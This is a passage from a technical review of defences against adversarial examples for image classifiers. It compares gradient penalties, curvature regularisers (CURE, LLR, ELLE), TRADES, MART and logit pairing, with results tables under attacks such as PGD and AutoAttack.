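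They also compared the loss at random points within the budget with a straight-line interpolation between other points. The average squared error was about 190 times smaller for the penalised network than for an ordinary one, but still more than twice that of the adversarially trained network. The objection is therefore partly right, because the penalty has less control over the loss away from the data. This is consistent with the accuracy gap widening as $\varepsilon$ grows. One explanation they offer is that the network overfits to the clean images, where the gradient is measured during training. Curvature penalties are meant to control the loss further from those images.

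Masking is a stronger charge, since it would mean that the robust accuracy itself is an illusion. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a series of checks against it, all at 4/255:

- AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, left 51.58% accuracy, compared with 54% for 100-step PGD.
- Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks with other losses raised it by 0.08.
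- Adversarial examples made for the PGD-trained transformer left 63.59% accuracy, so they were much weaker than attacks on the penalised network itself.
- PGD that followed the gradient's actual direction instead of its signs left 65%, so it was also weaker, as expected for an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

If the gradients were misleading, gradient-free attacks should have done much better than PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than under PGD by 7.1 points for the penalised network and 6.8 for the adversarially trained one, so the penalty seems to have inflated the PGD result only slightly more than adversarial training did. These results make serious masking unlikely. However, the study did not include an attack designed specifically for this defence, such as one that starts far from the clean image, where the penalty has the least control.

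Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried computing the penalty at images other than the clean ones. Training the PGD-trained transformer for one epoch with the penalty computed at adversarial examples raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.12% to 56.49%. Computing the penalty at images with random noise improved the original penalised network by less than half a point. It probably does matter where the gradient is measured during training, but a gain of 0.37 points is too small to settle the question, and getting the stronger result again requires searching for adversarial examples.

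### Later variants and their tests

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2025 review, calls AutoAttack evaluation an unwritten rule for new defences, but not all the later work on gradient penalties follows it. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises how strongly the most sensitive class score responds to a small $\ell_2$ change in the input. This improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small photographs, and updating the penalty only once every few iterations made the extra training time negligible. But the robustness tests used FGSM and PGD, attacks that masked gradients can defeat.

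The same weakness affects a proposal to penalise derivatives layer by layer. *DREG* (2026) argues that a network can have a well-behaved input gradient while individual layers amplify or distort the signal, and reports that its layer-wise penalty consistently outperformed an input-gradient penalty. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) applies this idea to CIFAR-10 and uses PGD as its attack.

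In August 2026, Tiana Johnson and Donsub Rim removed the input gradient from training altogether in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. Each ReLU layer replaces the negative values in its input with zero, and their method treats the difference between the values before and after as a correction. Training passes this correction through the remaining layers without their ReLUs, which gives one vector of score changes per ReLU layer. The penalty is high if adding a random multiple of such a vector to the model's scores would shift them away from the model's current answer.

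On MNIST, one epoch with the penalty took 12.7 seconds, about as long as with three-step PGD training, while 40-step PGD training took 110.5 seconds. Johnson and Rim measure the perturbation budget as a percentage of the image's length. Their main result, in their view, is that their network was about as robust as the PGD-trained ones at budgets up to 2%. But attacks of that size do little damage even to an undefended network, which still has 98.63% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2%, compared with 98.97% with the penalty and 99.02% with 40-step PGD training. At 15%, accuracy is 17.54% for the undefended network, 60.33% with the penalty and 76.03% with PGD training.

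Their checks do address masking. At a budget of 7.5%, accuracy was 94.94% under AutoAttack, 97.28% on examples transferred from a second network trained the same way, and 98.47% on examples from the undefended network. Direct attacks were the most effective, as they should be if masking is absent. The evidence is limited to MNIST, and the penalty relies on a description of the network that holds only near the clean image, so it has the same weakness at large budgets as a gradient penalty.

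*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) studies classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, a defence that fails the same checks. During training, the network picked a class at random according to its own probabilities, or sometimes uniformly, and received a reward for correct guesses. The training included no gradient penalty, but the resulting networks had smaller input gradients than ordinary ones, and the gradient's direction kept changing from one attack step to the next.

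Under PGD, a six-layer network trained by reinforcement learning on CIFAR-10 kept 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% after ordinary training. The $\ell_2$ budget was 7, or 14 times the usual one, so a score that high was already suspicious. AutoAttack's components removed almost the whole advantage. Its targeted PGD attack left 13.73% for the reinforcement-learned network and 13.58% for the ordinary one, and Square Attack left 11.96% and 11.6%. PGD examples made for the reinforcement-learned network left it with 48.84% accuracy, while examples transferred from the ordinary network left it with 8.29%. Adversarial examples still existed, but PGD could not find them by following the reinforcement-learned network's gradients, as Zou and colleagues also conclude.

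They recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training, which did better than adversarial training with the ordinary loss on every AutoAttack component they ran. Accuracy under Square Attack was 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for the ordinary loss, so some of the gain appears to be real. But the combined network still shows signs of masking, because its accuracy was 46.91% on PGD examples made for it and only 22.56% on examples made for the ordinary adversarially trained network.

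## Penalising curvature and non-linearity of the loss: CURE and LLR

A penalty on the input gradient leaves out the curvature term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the loss can still curve upwards within the attacker's budget. Two methods penalise this curvature. CURE (curvature regularisation, 2018) compares the input gradients at two nearby points. LLR (local linearity regulariser, 2019) searches within the attacker's budget for the point where a linear approximation of the loss is least accurate.

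### Adversarial training flattens the loss

Each eigenvalue of $H$ measures how sharply the loss bends along one direction. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,072 eigenvalues, and if all are close to zero, the loss is nearly straight in every direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues compared these eigenvalues before and after adversarial training in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). They took ResNet-18 networks already trained on ordinary images and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks helped separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

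A ReLU network's scores bend only at the kinks between its linear pieces, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared gradients a finite distance $h$ apart, which includes any kinks in between:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

On both datasets, the eigenvalues averaged over 100 test images were much smaller after adversarial training. The decision boundary was also flatter and further from the image.

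The flatter loss changed which attacks worked. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7-step PGD | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20-step PGD | 0.2% | 56.9% |

DeepFool, the attack that supplied the training examples, repeatedly steps towards a linear estimate of the decision boundary. Before the extra training, 20-step PGD was far stronger than FGSM. Afterwards the two were only about 4 points apart, because the gradient at the clean image had become a good predictor of the loss further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, since a simple attack works nearly as well as an elaborate one on the more robust network.

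### How curvature brings adversarial examples closer

A flatter loss could still be a side effect of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a direct connection in a simplified problem, with two classes, changes measured in $\ell_2$, and a loss that is exactly quadratic near the image. Let $g$ be the input gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, and $c$ the amount by which the loss has to rise before the model's answer changes. A change of length $r$ can raise the loss by at most $\|g\|r + \tfrac12\nu r^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $r$ gives a distance that every successful attack must cover:

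$$r \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

The same formula with $|g \cdot u|$ in place of $\|g\|$ also gives an upper limit on the distance the attacker needs, because the attacker can always move along $u$, the direction in which the loss bends most.

Take a gradient of length 1, a loss gap $c$ of 1, and $g \cdot u = 0.5$:

| Curvature $\nu$ | No attack succeeds below | Some attack succeeds by |
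| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With a curvature of 100, the nearest adversarial example is more than seven times closer to the image than it would be under a linear loss with the same value and gradient at the image.

The last column also gives the lower bound for a gradient half as long, since the formula is the same. Halving the gradient doubles the guaranteed distance from 1 to 2 when the loss is linear, but only raises it from 0.13 to 0.14 at a curvature of 100. A gradient penalty alone therefore achieves very little where the loss curves sharply.

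The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between these directions was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and two random directions score about 0.02. The bounds are therefore fairly tight for the adversarially trained network as long as the quadratic approximation holds, which it may not over a budget of 8/255.

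### The CURE penalty

To test whether flattening causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to flatten the loss without training on adversarial examples. Their ideal penalty was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$. But each direction needs its own backward pass, and most directions say little because only a few eigenvalues are large. They used a single direction instead, the signs of the gradient, which earlier work and their own alignment measurements suggested was one of high curvature. One training step works as follows:

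1. Compute the input gradient at the image $x$.
2. Take its signs and scale them to a vector $z$ of length 1.
3. Move a distance $h$ along $z$ and compute the input gradient there.
4. Add the squared difference between the two gradients to the ordinary loss:

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2$$

5. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights, which requires double backpropagation.

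Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at the image and a slope of 100 beyond a bend 0.01 away. A squared-gradient penalty at the image is 1. If CURE's second point lies past the bend, CURE's penalty is $99^2$, or 9,801. The second point lies in the same direction as an FGSM attack, but CURE uses it only to measure the change in gradient and does not train on the loss there. A loss with a slope of 100 everywhere would therefore incur no CURE penalty.

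Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to ordinary pretrained networks for 20 epochs, increasing $h$ gradually over the first five. They compared the results on CIFAR-10 with the figures that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training. Robust accuracy is under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Network and measure | Ordinary training | CURE | PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, clean accuracy | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
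| ResNet-18, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean accuracy | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust accuracy | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of PGD training's robust accuracy on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, its robust accuracy was 28.4%, compared with 33% reported for adversarial training. The paper's abstract calls CURE's performance "on par with adversarial training", which is generous given a gap of 4 to 7 points. The main text says the results are slightly worse and suggests that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings may be the cause.

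The robustness doesn't seem to come from masked gradients. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone, left accuracy at 44.5%, so it was weaker than PGD, as expected when gradients aren't masked. The sum of squared eigenvalues also fell during training, even though the penalty acts on only one direction per image.

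This is good evidence that flattening the loss is enough to produce most of the robustness of PGD training. CURE also took less computation, since its penalty takes two backward passes per batch and the network needs only 20 extra epochs, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a strong training attack takes around ten backward passes. But they did not show that nothing else contributes to robustness, and the remaining gap suggests that something else does.

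### Why training needs several attack steps

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, came to the same property of the loss from the cost of adversarial training. Using fewer attack steps is the obvious way to save computation, but the resulting networks often break under stronger attacks. To find out why, they measured the largest error that a straight-line prediction makes anywhere within the budget:

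$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\,\big|$$

They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD with different numbers of steps, at 8/255, and estimated $\gamma$ on the training images with a separate 50-step search. Robust accuracy is under their strongest attack:

| PGD steps in training | Rough size of $\gamma$ | Clean | Robust |
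| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

An error of 10 is very large, since a cross-entropy of 10 means that the model gives the correct class a probability of about 0.005%. With only one or two attack steps, a network can reduce its training loss without becoming robust, by making the loss so jagged that a short search misses the points where it is high. Four steps were enough to prevent this, and further steps made almost no difference.

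### The LLR objective

The definition of $\gamma$ leads directly to a bound. The change in loss under any allowed attack is the change that the gradient predicts plus the error of that prediction, so

$$|L(x+\delta) - L(x)| \;\le\; |\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

If the slope term is 0.3 for every allowed change and $\gamma$ is 0.1, no attack within the budget can raise the loss by more than 0.4. Qin and colleagues penalise both quantities:

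$$L(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{\text{LLR}} \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

Here $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the change at which the straight-line prediction is worst. Training finds this change with a few PGD-like steps that increase the prediction error instead of the loss, then holds it fixed while updating the weights. Because the method needs a smooth loss, Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of similar shape.

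LLR therefore still searches within the budget, unlike a gradient penalty. The search can be shorter than in direct training because a jagged loss now raises the training objective instead of lowering it. With the slope term switched off, two search steps gave 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while direct training with two PGD steps gave 0%. One search step gave only 1.6%.

That comparison probably understates how well direct training can work. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a smaller network against two-step PGD and kept 48.43% accuracy under a 50-step attack with 10 restarts. They attribute the difference mainly to their learning-rate schedule, to taking steps of half the budget, and to using the gradient's signs where Qin and colleagues had used the Adam optimiser. The two tests used different attacks, but Andriushchenko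 and Flammarion consider the gap too large to be explained by that. At 16/255 their two-step training also became unreliable, with an average accuracy of 9.92% and large differences between runs. With careful tuning, two steps can therefore be enough at the usual budget, but the failure that LLR addresses returns at larger budgets.

### LLR against direct training, CURE and TRADES

Qin and colleagues compared four methods on the same CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet with softplus activations. One was TRADES, which penalises the difference between the model's outputs on clean and adversarial images. The weak attack was 20-step PGD. The very strong one aimed at every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starts:

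| Method | Clean | Weak attack | Very strong attack | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct training (PGD) | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% | 8.15 |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% | 3.90 |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% | 2.50 |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% | 3.63 |

Direct training came first under the weak attack and third under the very strong one. On a slightly smaller network, the methods ranked in the same order under both attacks. Qin and colleagues suspect that direct training leaves some gradient masking. On the smaller network, they measured 45.43% for their version of CURE and 37.57% for the original. They credit most of the improvement in all their reimplemented methods to the learning-rate schedule, so differences of a few points between papers may reflect tuning more than the methods.

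The CIFAR-10 networks in the table trained with 15 search steps, so LLR's lead there did not depend on a short search. The savings came on ImageNet, where LLR needed only 2 steps, compared with 30 for direct training. With a 152-layer residual network and a budget of 4/255, the results on 1,000 test images were:

| Method | Search steps | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct training (PGD) | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
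| Direct training with denoising layers | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |

On 128 Google TPU cores, 110 epochs took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with direct training, a fivefold speed-up. Much of the speed-up depends on using 30 steps for direct training. Four steps had been enough on CIFAR-10, and Qin and colleagues did not report a baseline with fewer steps for ImageNet. They also left out their strongest attack on ImageNet, because trying all the wrong classes would have taken up to several days on 50 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, LLR had lost less accuracy than direct training when they switched to that attack, so it would probably have kept its lead on ImageNet.

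At 16/255 the advantage disappeared. LLR, using 10 search steps, reached 6.1% robust accuracy and 51.2% clean accuracy, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for direct training. Qin and colleagues question whether a model should have to withstand changes this large. In one photograph of a bobsled, the attack removed the kerb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background.

### Straight but not steep

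Both methods encourage the loss to be more linear, which seems to contradict the best-known explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted view. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their result somewhat surprising because it seemed to conflict with this explanation.

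In Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the harm comes from the slope of the loss. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 8/255, a perfectly linear loss rises by about 3.1 if its gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 100, but by only about 0.16 if the norm is 5, so only the loss with the larger gradient is easy to attack.

The two claims also concern different functions. Goodfellow and colleagues described how a network's internal values and scores respond to the input, whereas CURE and LLR straighten the loss. In logistic regression the score is linear, but the loss is almost flat at a margin of 5 and has a slope of nearly −1 with respect to the margin at −5. If the weights are large enough for an attack to move an image from one margin to the other, the loss must curve in between. A steep linear score therefore produces a curved loss, and straightening that loss requires making the score less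 steep.

This also explains why CURE can work without penalising the slope. A loss that is low at the image and straight over the whole budget cannot be steep, because cross-entropy is never negative. If some change to the image raises the loss by a certain amount, the opposite change must lower it by the same amount, so the rise can't be larger than the clean loss. With a clean loss of 0.1, the loss under attack is at most 0.2, and the correct class keeps a probability of at least about 82%. If the loss departs from a straight line by up to $\gamma$, the attacked loss is at most $2(L(x) + \gamma)$ by the same reasoning.

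Qin and colleagues proved a related result, which uses $\gamma$ to bound the slope term for cross-entropy and squared error, up to the error of a quadratic approximation. Their experiments fit this result fairly well. Removing the slope term from LLR lowered robust accuracy only from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, but from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, so penalising the slope as well as $\gamma$ can still improve robust accuracy.

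*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation by counting the linear pieces between an image and its FGSM version. The two images were on different pieces, and there were more pieces along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The paper's conclusion that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation seems too strong, because a function can have many small kinks and still stay close to a straight line. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error of the straight-line prediction itself and found it much larger for FGSM changes than for random ones, which supports CURE's choice of direction.

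The undefended ResNet-18's loss was both steep and curved. A single straight step of 4 levels reduced the model's accuracy from about 95% to 38%, so the slope alone was enough to fool it on most images. PGD, which can follow the curvature, fooled it on nearly all the others.

### Later tests and present use

Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 52.84% robust accuracy for LLR's published CIFAR-10 network, almost exactly the reported 52.81%. It was the only one of their 49 non-random networks whose reported accuracy they failed to lower. They note that Qin and colleagues' own test, with 180 restarts of 200 steps, used far more computation than AutoAttack. CURE's WideResNet fell from 41.4% to 38.50% and its ResNet-18 from 36.3% to 33.70%. Mądry and colleagues' network lost a similar 3 points, so these drops are no sign of serious masking. By this measure LLR was almost 9 points more robust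 than Mądry and colleagues' network and about level with TRADES (53.08%), while CURE was clearly less robust than all three.

Neither method is competitive today as a defence on its own. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked LLR 69th and CURE 87th among its 99 CIFAR-10 entries, and the leading network had 73.71% robust accuracy. Much of that lead comes from larger networks and extra training images, so the ranking is weak evidence of how LLR would perform with the same resources.

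A model trained against one-step attacks can suddenly lose all robustness to PGD during training, and researchers now use curvature and linearity mainly to prevent this. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training ended with 0.02% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Adding the CURE penalty raised this to 47.25%, close to the 47.58% they got with their own penalty, GradAlign, which compares only the directions of two gradients. At 16/255, CURE still prevented the collapse, but its accuracy was 25.38%, compared with 28.88% for GradAlign.

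The main drawback of these penalties is double backpropagation, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoided it with a penalty called ELLE that uses only loss values. It picks two random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ within the budget and a random point between them, and penalises the squared difference between the loss there and a straight-line interpolation:

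$$\big|L\big((1-a)x_a + a x_b\big) - (1-a)L(x_a) - aL(x_b)\big|^2$$

For a smooth loss, the difference inside the bars is approximately $a(1-a)/2$ times the second derivative along the line between the two points, so ELLE is also a curvature penalty. Training with ELLE took 6.3 minutes, compared with 5.1 for FGSM alone and 15.9 with GradAlign. A version that switches the penalty on only when the loss suddenly becomes less linear reached 44.32% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In the same comparison, CURE reached 43.60%, and a form of LLR that saves computation by using a random change instead of a search reached 42.18%. Ten-step PGD training did better, at 46.95%, and at 16/255 it led all of them by more than 6 points.

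By 2026 curvature was also being used to warn of a fall in robust accuracy. *SORA* measures the angle between the input gradient at the start of a one-step attack and the gradient at the resulting adversarial example. Training already computes almost everything needed for both gradients, so the measurement adds little computation. For small steps, the angle grows with the part of the curvature that turns the gradient. On CIFAR-10 the angle rose before robust accuracy fell, and earlier than ELLE's measure did. SORA also uses the two gradients to adjust the size of the attack step during training.

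Some curvature can help, at least in the network's components. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the activation function bends and found that adversarial training worked best when its largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Sharper activations hurt robustness, but flatter ones limited what the network could represent. The same range was best across several architectures, datasets and adversarial training methods.

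## Penalties computed on adversarial examples: TRADES and adversarial logit pairing

Some methods, such as nuclear-norm adversarial training, search for an adversarial example but use it only in a penalty on the change in the model's outputs. Unlike a gradient penalty, this penalty measures the change at the full distance $\varepsilon$, though only for the perturbation that the search finds.

### Virtual adversarial training

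Direct adversarial training needs the correct label, because the attack is designed to make that label less likely. Virtual adversarial training measures how far a small change to the input can move the model's current prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct, so its penalty also works on unlabelled images. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and extended it in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

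The usual measure of the difference between two outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For class probabilities $p$ on the clean image and $q$ on the altered one, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the model's outputs on the clean and altered images are identical. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10% on the clean image and 60% and 40% on the altered one, the divergence is about 0.23.

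The penalty is the largest divergence that any change of $\ell_2$ length up to $\varepsilon$ can produce. FGSM can't find this change, because the divergence is at its minimum at the clean image and its gradient there is zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore take a tiny step away first:

1. Pick a random direction and move the image $10^{-6}$ along it.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to the image at that point.
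3. Scale this gradient to length $\varepsilon$ and add it to the clean image.
4. Compute the divergence between the clean output and the output on the altered image, and add it to the loss.

Steps 1 and 2 are one round of the power method, applied to the second derivatives of the divergence. More rounds would come closer to the most damaging direction, but one was enough in the paper's experiments. With one round, training takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. The weight update treats the clean output as fixed, as if it were a label, hence the word "virtual".

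The aim was better accuracy on ordinary test images. On MNIST, the method lowered the test error from 1.11% to 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for adversarial training with labels and 0.84% for a version that used random directions. The choice of direction mattered more when labels were scarce. On CIFAR-10, with only 4,000 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, the error was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for random directions. These figures don't measure robustness to an attacker, but TRADES later used almost the same penalty as a defence.

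### The TRADES loss

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error rate under attack, as described earlier, into the ordinary error rate and the boundary error (the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary). A designer can then choose how much weight to give each part.

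Neither error rate is differentiable, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both with smoother losses. In the two-class case the model gives a single score $f(x)$, whose sign is its answer, and the objective is

$$\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a loss that is high for negative values, such as the logistic loss. The product $f(x)f(x')$ is negative exactly when the attack changes the model's answer. They proved that terms of this kind give an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for every classifier and every distribution of data. For a network that distinguishes 1s from 3s in MNIST, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

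With more than two classes, the method, called TRADES, minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's vector of class probabilities. The original paper writes the weight as $1/\lambda$, and later papers mostly call it $\beta$. The proof covers only the two-class objective and an exact maximum, so Zhang and colleagues describe the version for deep networks as heuristic.

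The inner search runs PGD on the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. For CIFAR-10, it takes 10 steps of 0.007 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. It starts from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, because here too the gradient is zero at the clean image. The weight update then backpropagates through both the clean and adversarial outputs, whereas virtual adversarial training treats the clean output as a constant.

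The TRADES penalty doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adds such images to the training data, using the outputs of an ordinarily trained model in place of the missing labels.

As with a gradient penalty, training needs the ordinary loss too, because a classifier that produces the same output for every input has a penalty of zero. For the same reason, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects consistency alone as a definition of robustness.

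### When the model is already wrong

TRADES and direct training differ most on images that the model misclassifies before any attack. Take two classes and an attacker who can move the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, by up to 1 in either direction. The model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on one image and 10% on another:

| | Clean probability 90% | Clean probability 10% |
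| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean loss | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Probability after the direct attack | 76.8% | 3.9% |
| Direct adversarial loss | 0.264 | 3.237 |
| Probability after the TRADES search | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| TRADES penalty, before weighting | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| TRADES loss with $\beta = 6$ | 0.457 | 2.654 |

On the first image, both searches find the same change. On the second, which the model already gets wrong, the direct attack lowers the correct class's probability from 10% to 3.9%, while the TRADES search raises it to 23.2% because that gives a larger divergence (0.059 rather than 0.035). Training can then reduce the penalty by lowering the correct class's probability on the altered image, which is the opposite of what the defender wants. The clean loss of 2.303 still pushes the model towards the right answer, but only at the clean image.

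This is a side effect of the bound. The boundary error counts only correctly classified inputs, but the penalty applies to all of them.

MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives more weight to the penalty on misclassified images. Like direct training, it uses a version of the cross-entropy at the adversarial example, but it adds a KL penalty multiplied by one minus the correct class's probability on the clean image. In the example, this factor is 0.1 for the first image and 0.9 for the second, which the model misclassifies. MART also finds its adversarial examples with the ordinary attack on the cross-entropy, so the search lowers the correct class's probability on the second image from 10% to 3.9%.

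### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network and attacked it with 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct (Mądry and colleagues' network) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

With 1,000 attack steps, the last network still had 56.43% accuracy. On a smaller network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 steadily lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64%, so $\beta$ controls the balance between the two. TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the models' final labels.

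The same experiments included a network trained with a gradient penalty like Ross and Doshi-Velez's, which had 0% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy of 95.34% was about the same as an ordinary network's, so the penalty was probably too weak to have much effect, and the result is weak evidence about gradient penalties in general.

Under AutoAttack, TRADES kept a lead of 9 points over Mądry and colleagues' network. But the two networks came from different groups with different training settings. A fairer comparison is in Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, who trained the same networks with all three methods, using 10-step attacks, 100 epochs and a budget of 8/255, as baselines for a method of their own. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack:

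| Dataset and network | Direct | TRADES | MART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.04% / 44.28% | 84.02% / 46.98% | 81.92% / 45.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 87.57% / 48.18% | 86.39% / 49.33% | 86.79% / 48.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.26% / 21.26% | 59.02% / 23.05% | 57.92% / 22.19% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 62.71% / 23.70% | 61.88% / 25.51% | 61.39% / 23.96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 50.33% / 16.42% | 49.95% / 14.80% | 48.05% / 16.92% |
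| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 52.78% / 18.79% | 53.96% / 18.20% | 52.06% / 19.31% |

TRADES is the most robust of the three on both CIFAR datasets, but it leads direct training by only 1 to 3 points, and it comes last on Tiny ImageNet. Qin and colleagues also found TRADES less than a point ahead of direct training under their strongest attack. Most of the original 9-point lead therefore probably came from training settings, not the loss. Under the weaker test, 20-step PGD, MART scored higher than TRADES on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with 52.12% against 51.59%.

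Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, proved that if a true distance replaces the KL divergence and $\beta$ is at least 1, the TRADES objective is between 1 and $1 + 2\beta$ times the direct one. This is a theoretical reason to expect similar results from the two objectives, but at $\beta = 6$ the bound allows a factor of 13, so they can still favour quite different models.

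### Adversarial logit pairing

A similar penalty had failed badly the year before TRADES appeared. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted to defend ImageNet classifiers, for which nobody had yet managed PGD training. They ran it on 53 machines for about six days, training on clean and adversarial images together, and then added

$$\lambda \, \big\| f(x) - f(x') \big\|_2$$

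where $f(x)$ is the vector of class scores before the softmax, known as logits, and $x'$ is the adversarial version of $x$. (Some implementations square the distance.) Their argument was that adversarial training teaches a model to call an altered cat a cat, but never tells it that this is the same cat as in the original picture. The penalty supplies that information.

Adversarial logit pairing compares the model's scores directly, whereas the KL penalty compares the probabilities computed from them. Changing the scores from (5, 3, 1) to (7, 5, 3) leaves every probability the same, so the KL divergence is zero, but logit pairing penalises the change. Kannan and colleagues found that their penalty beat virtual adversarial training on MNIST.

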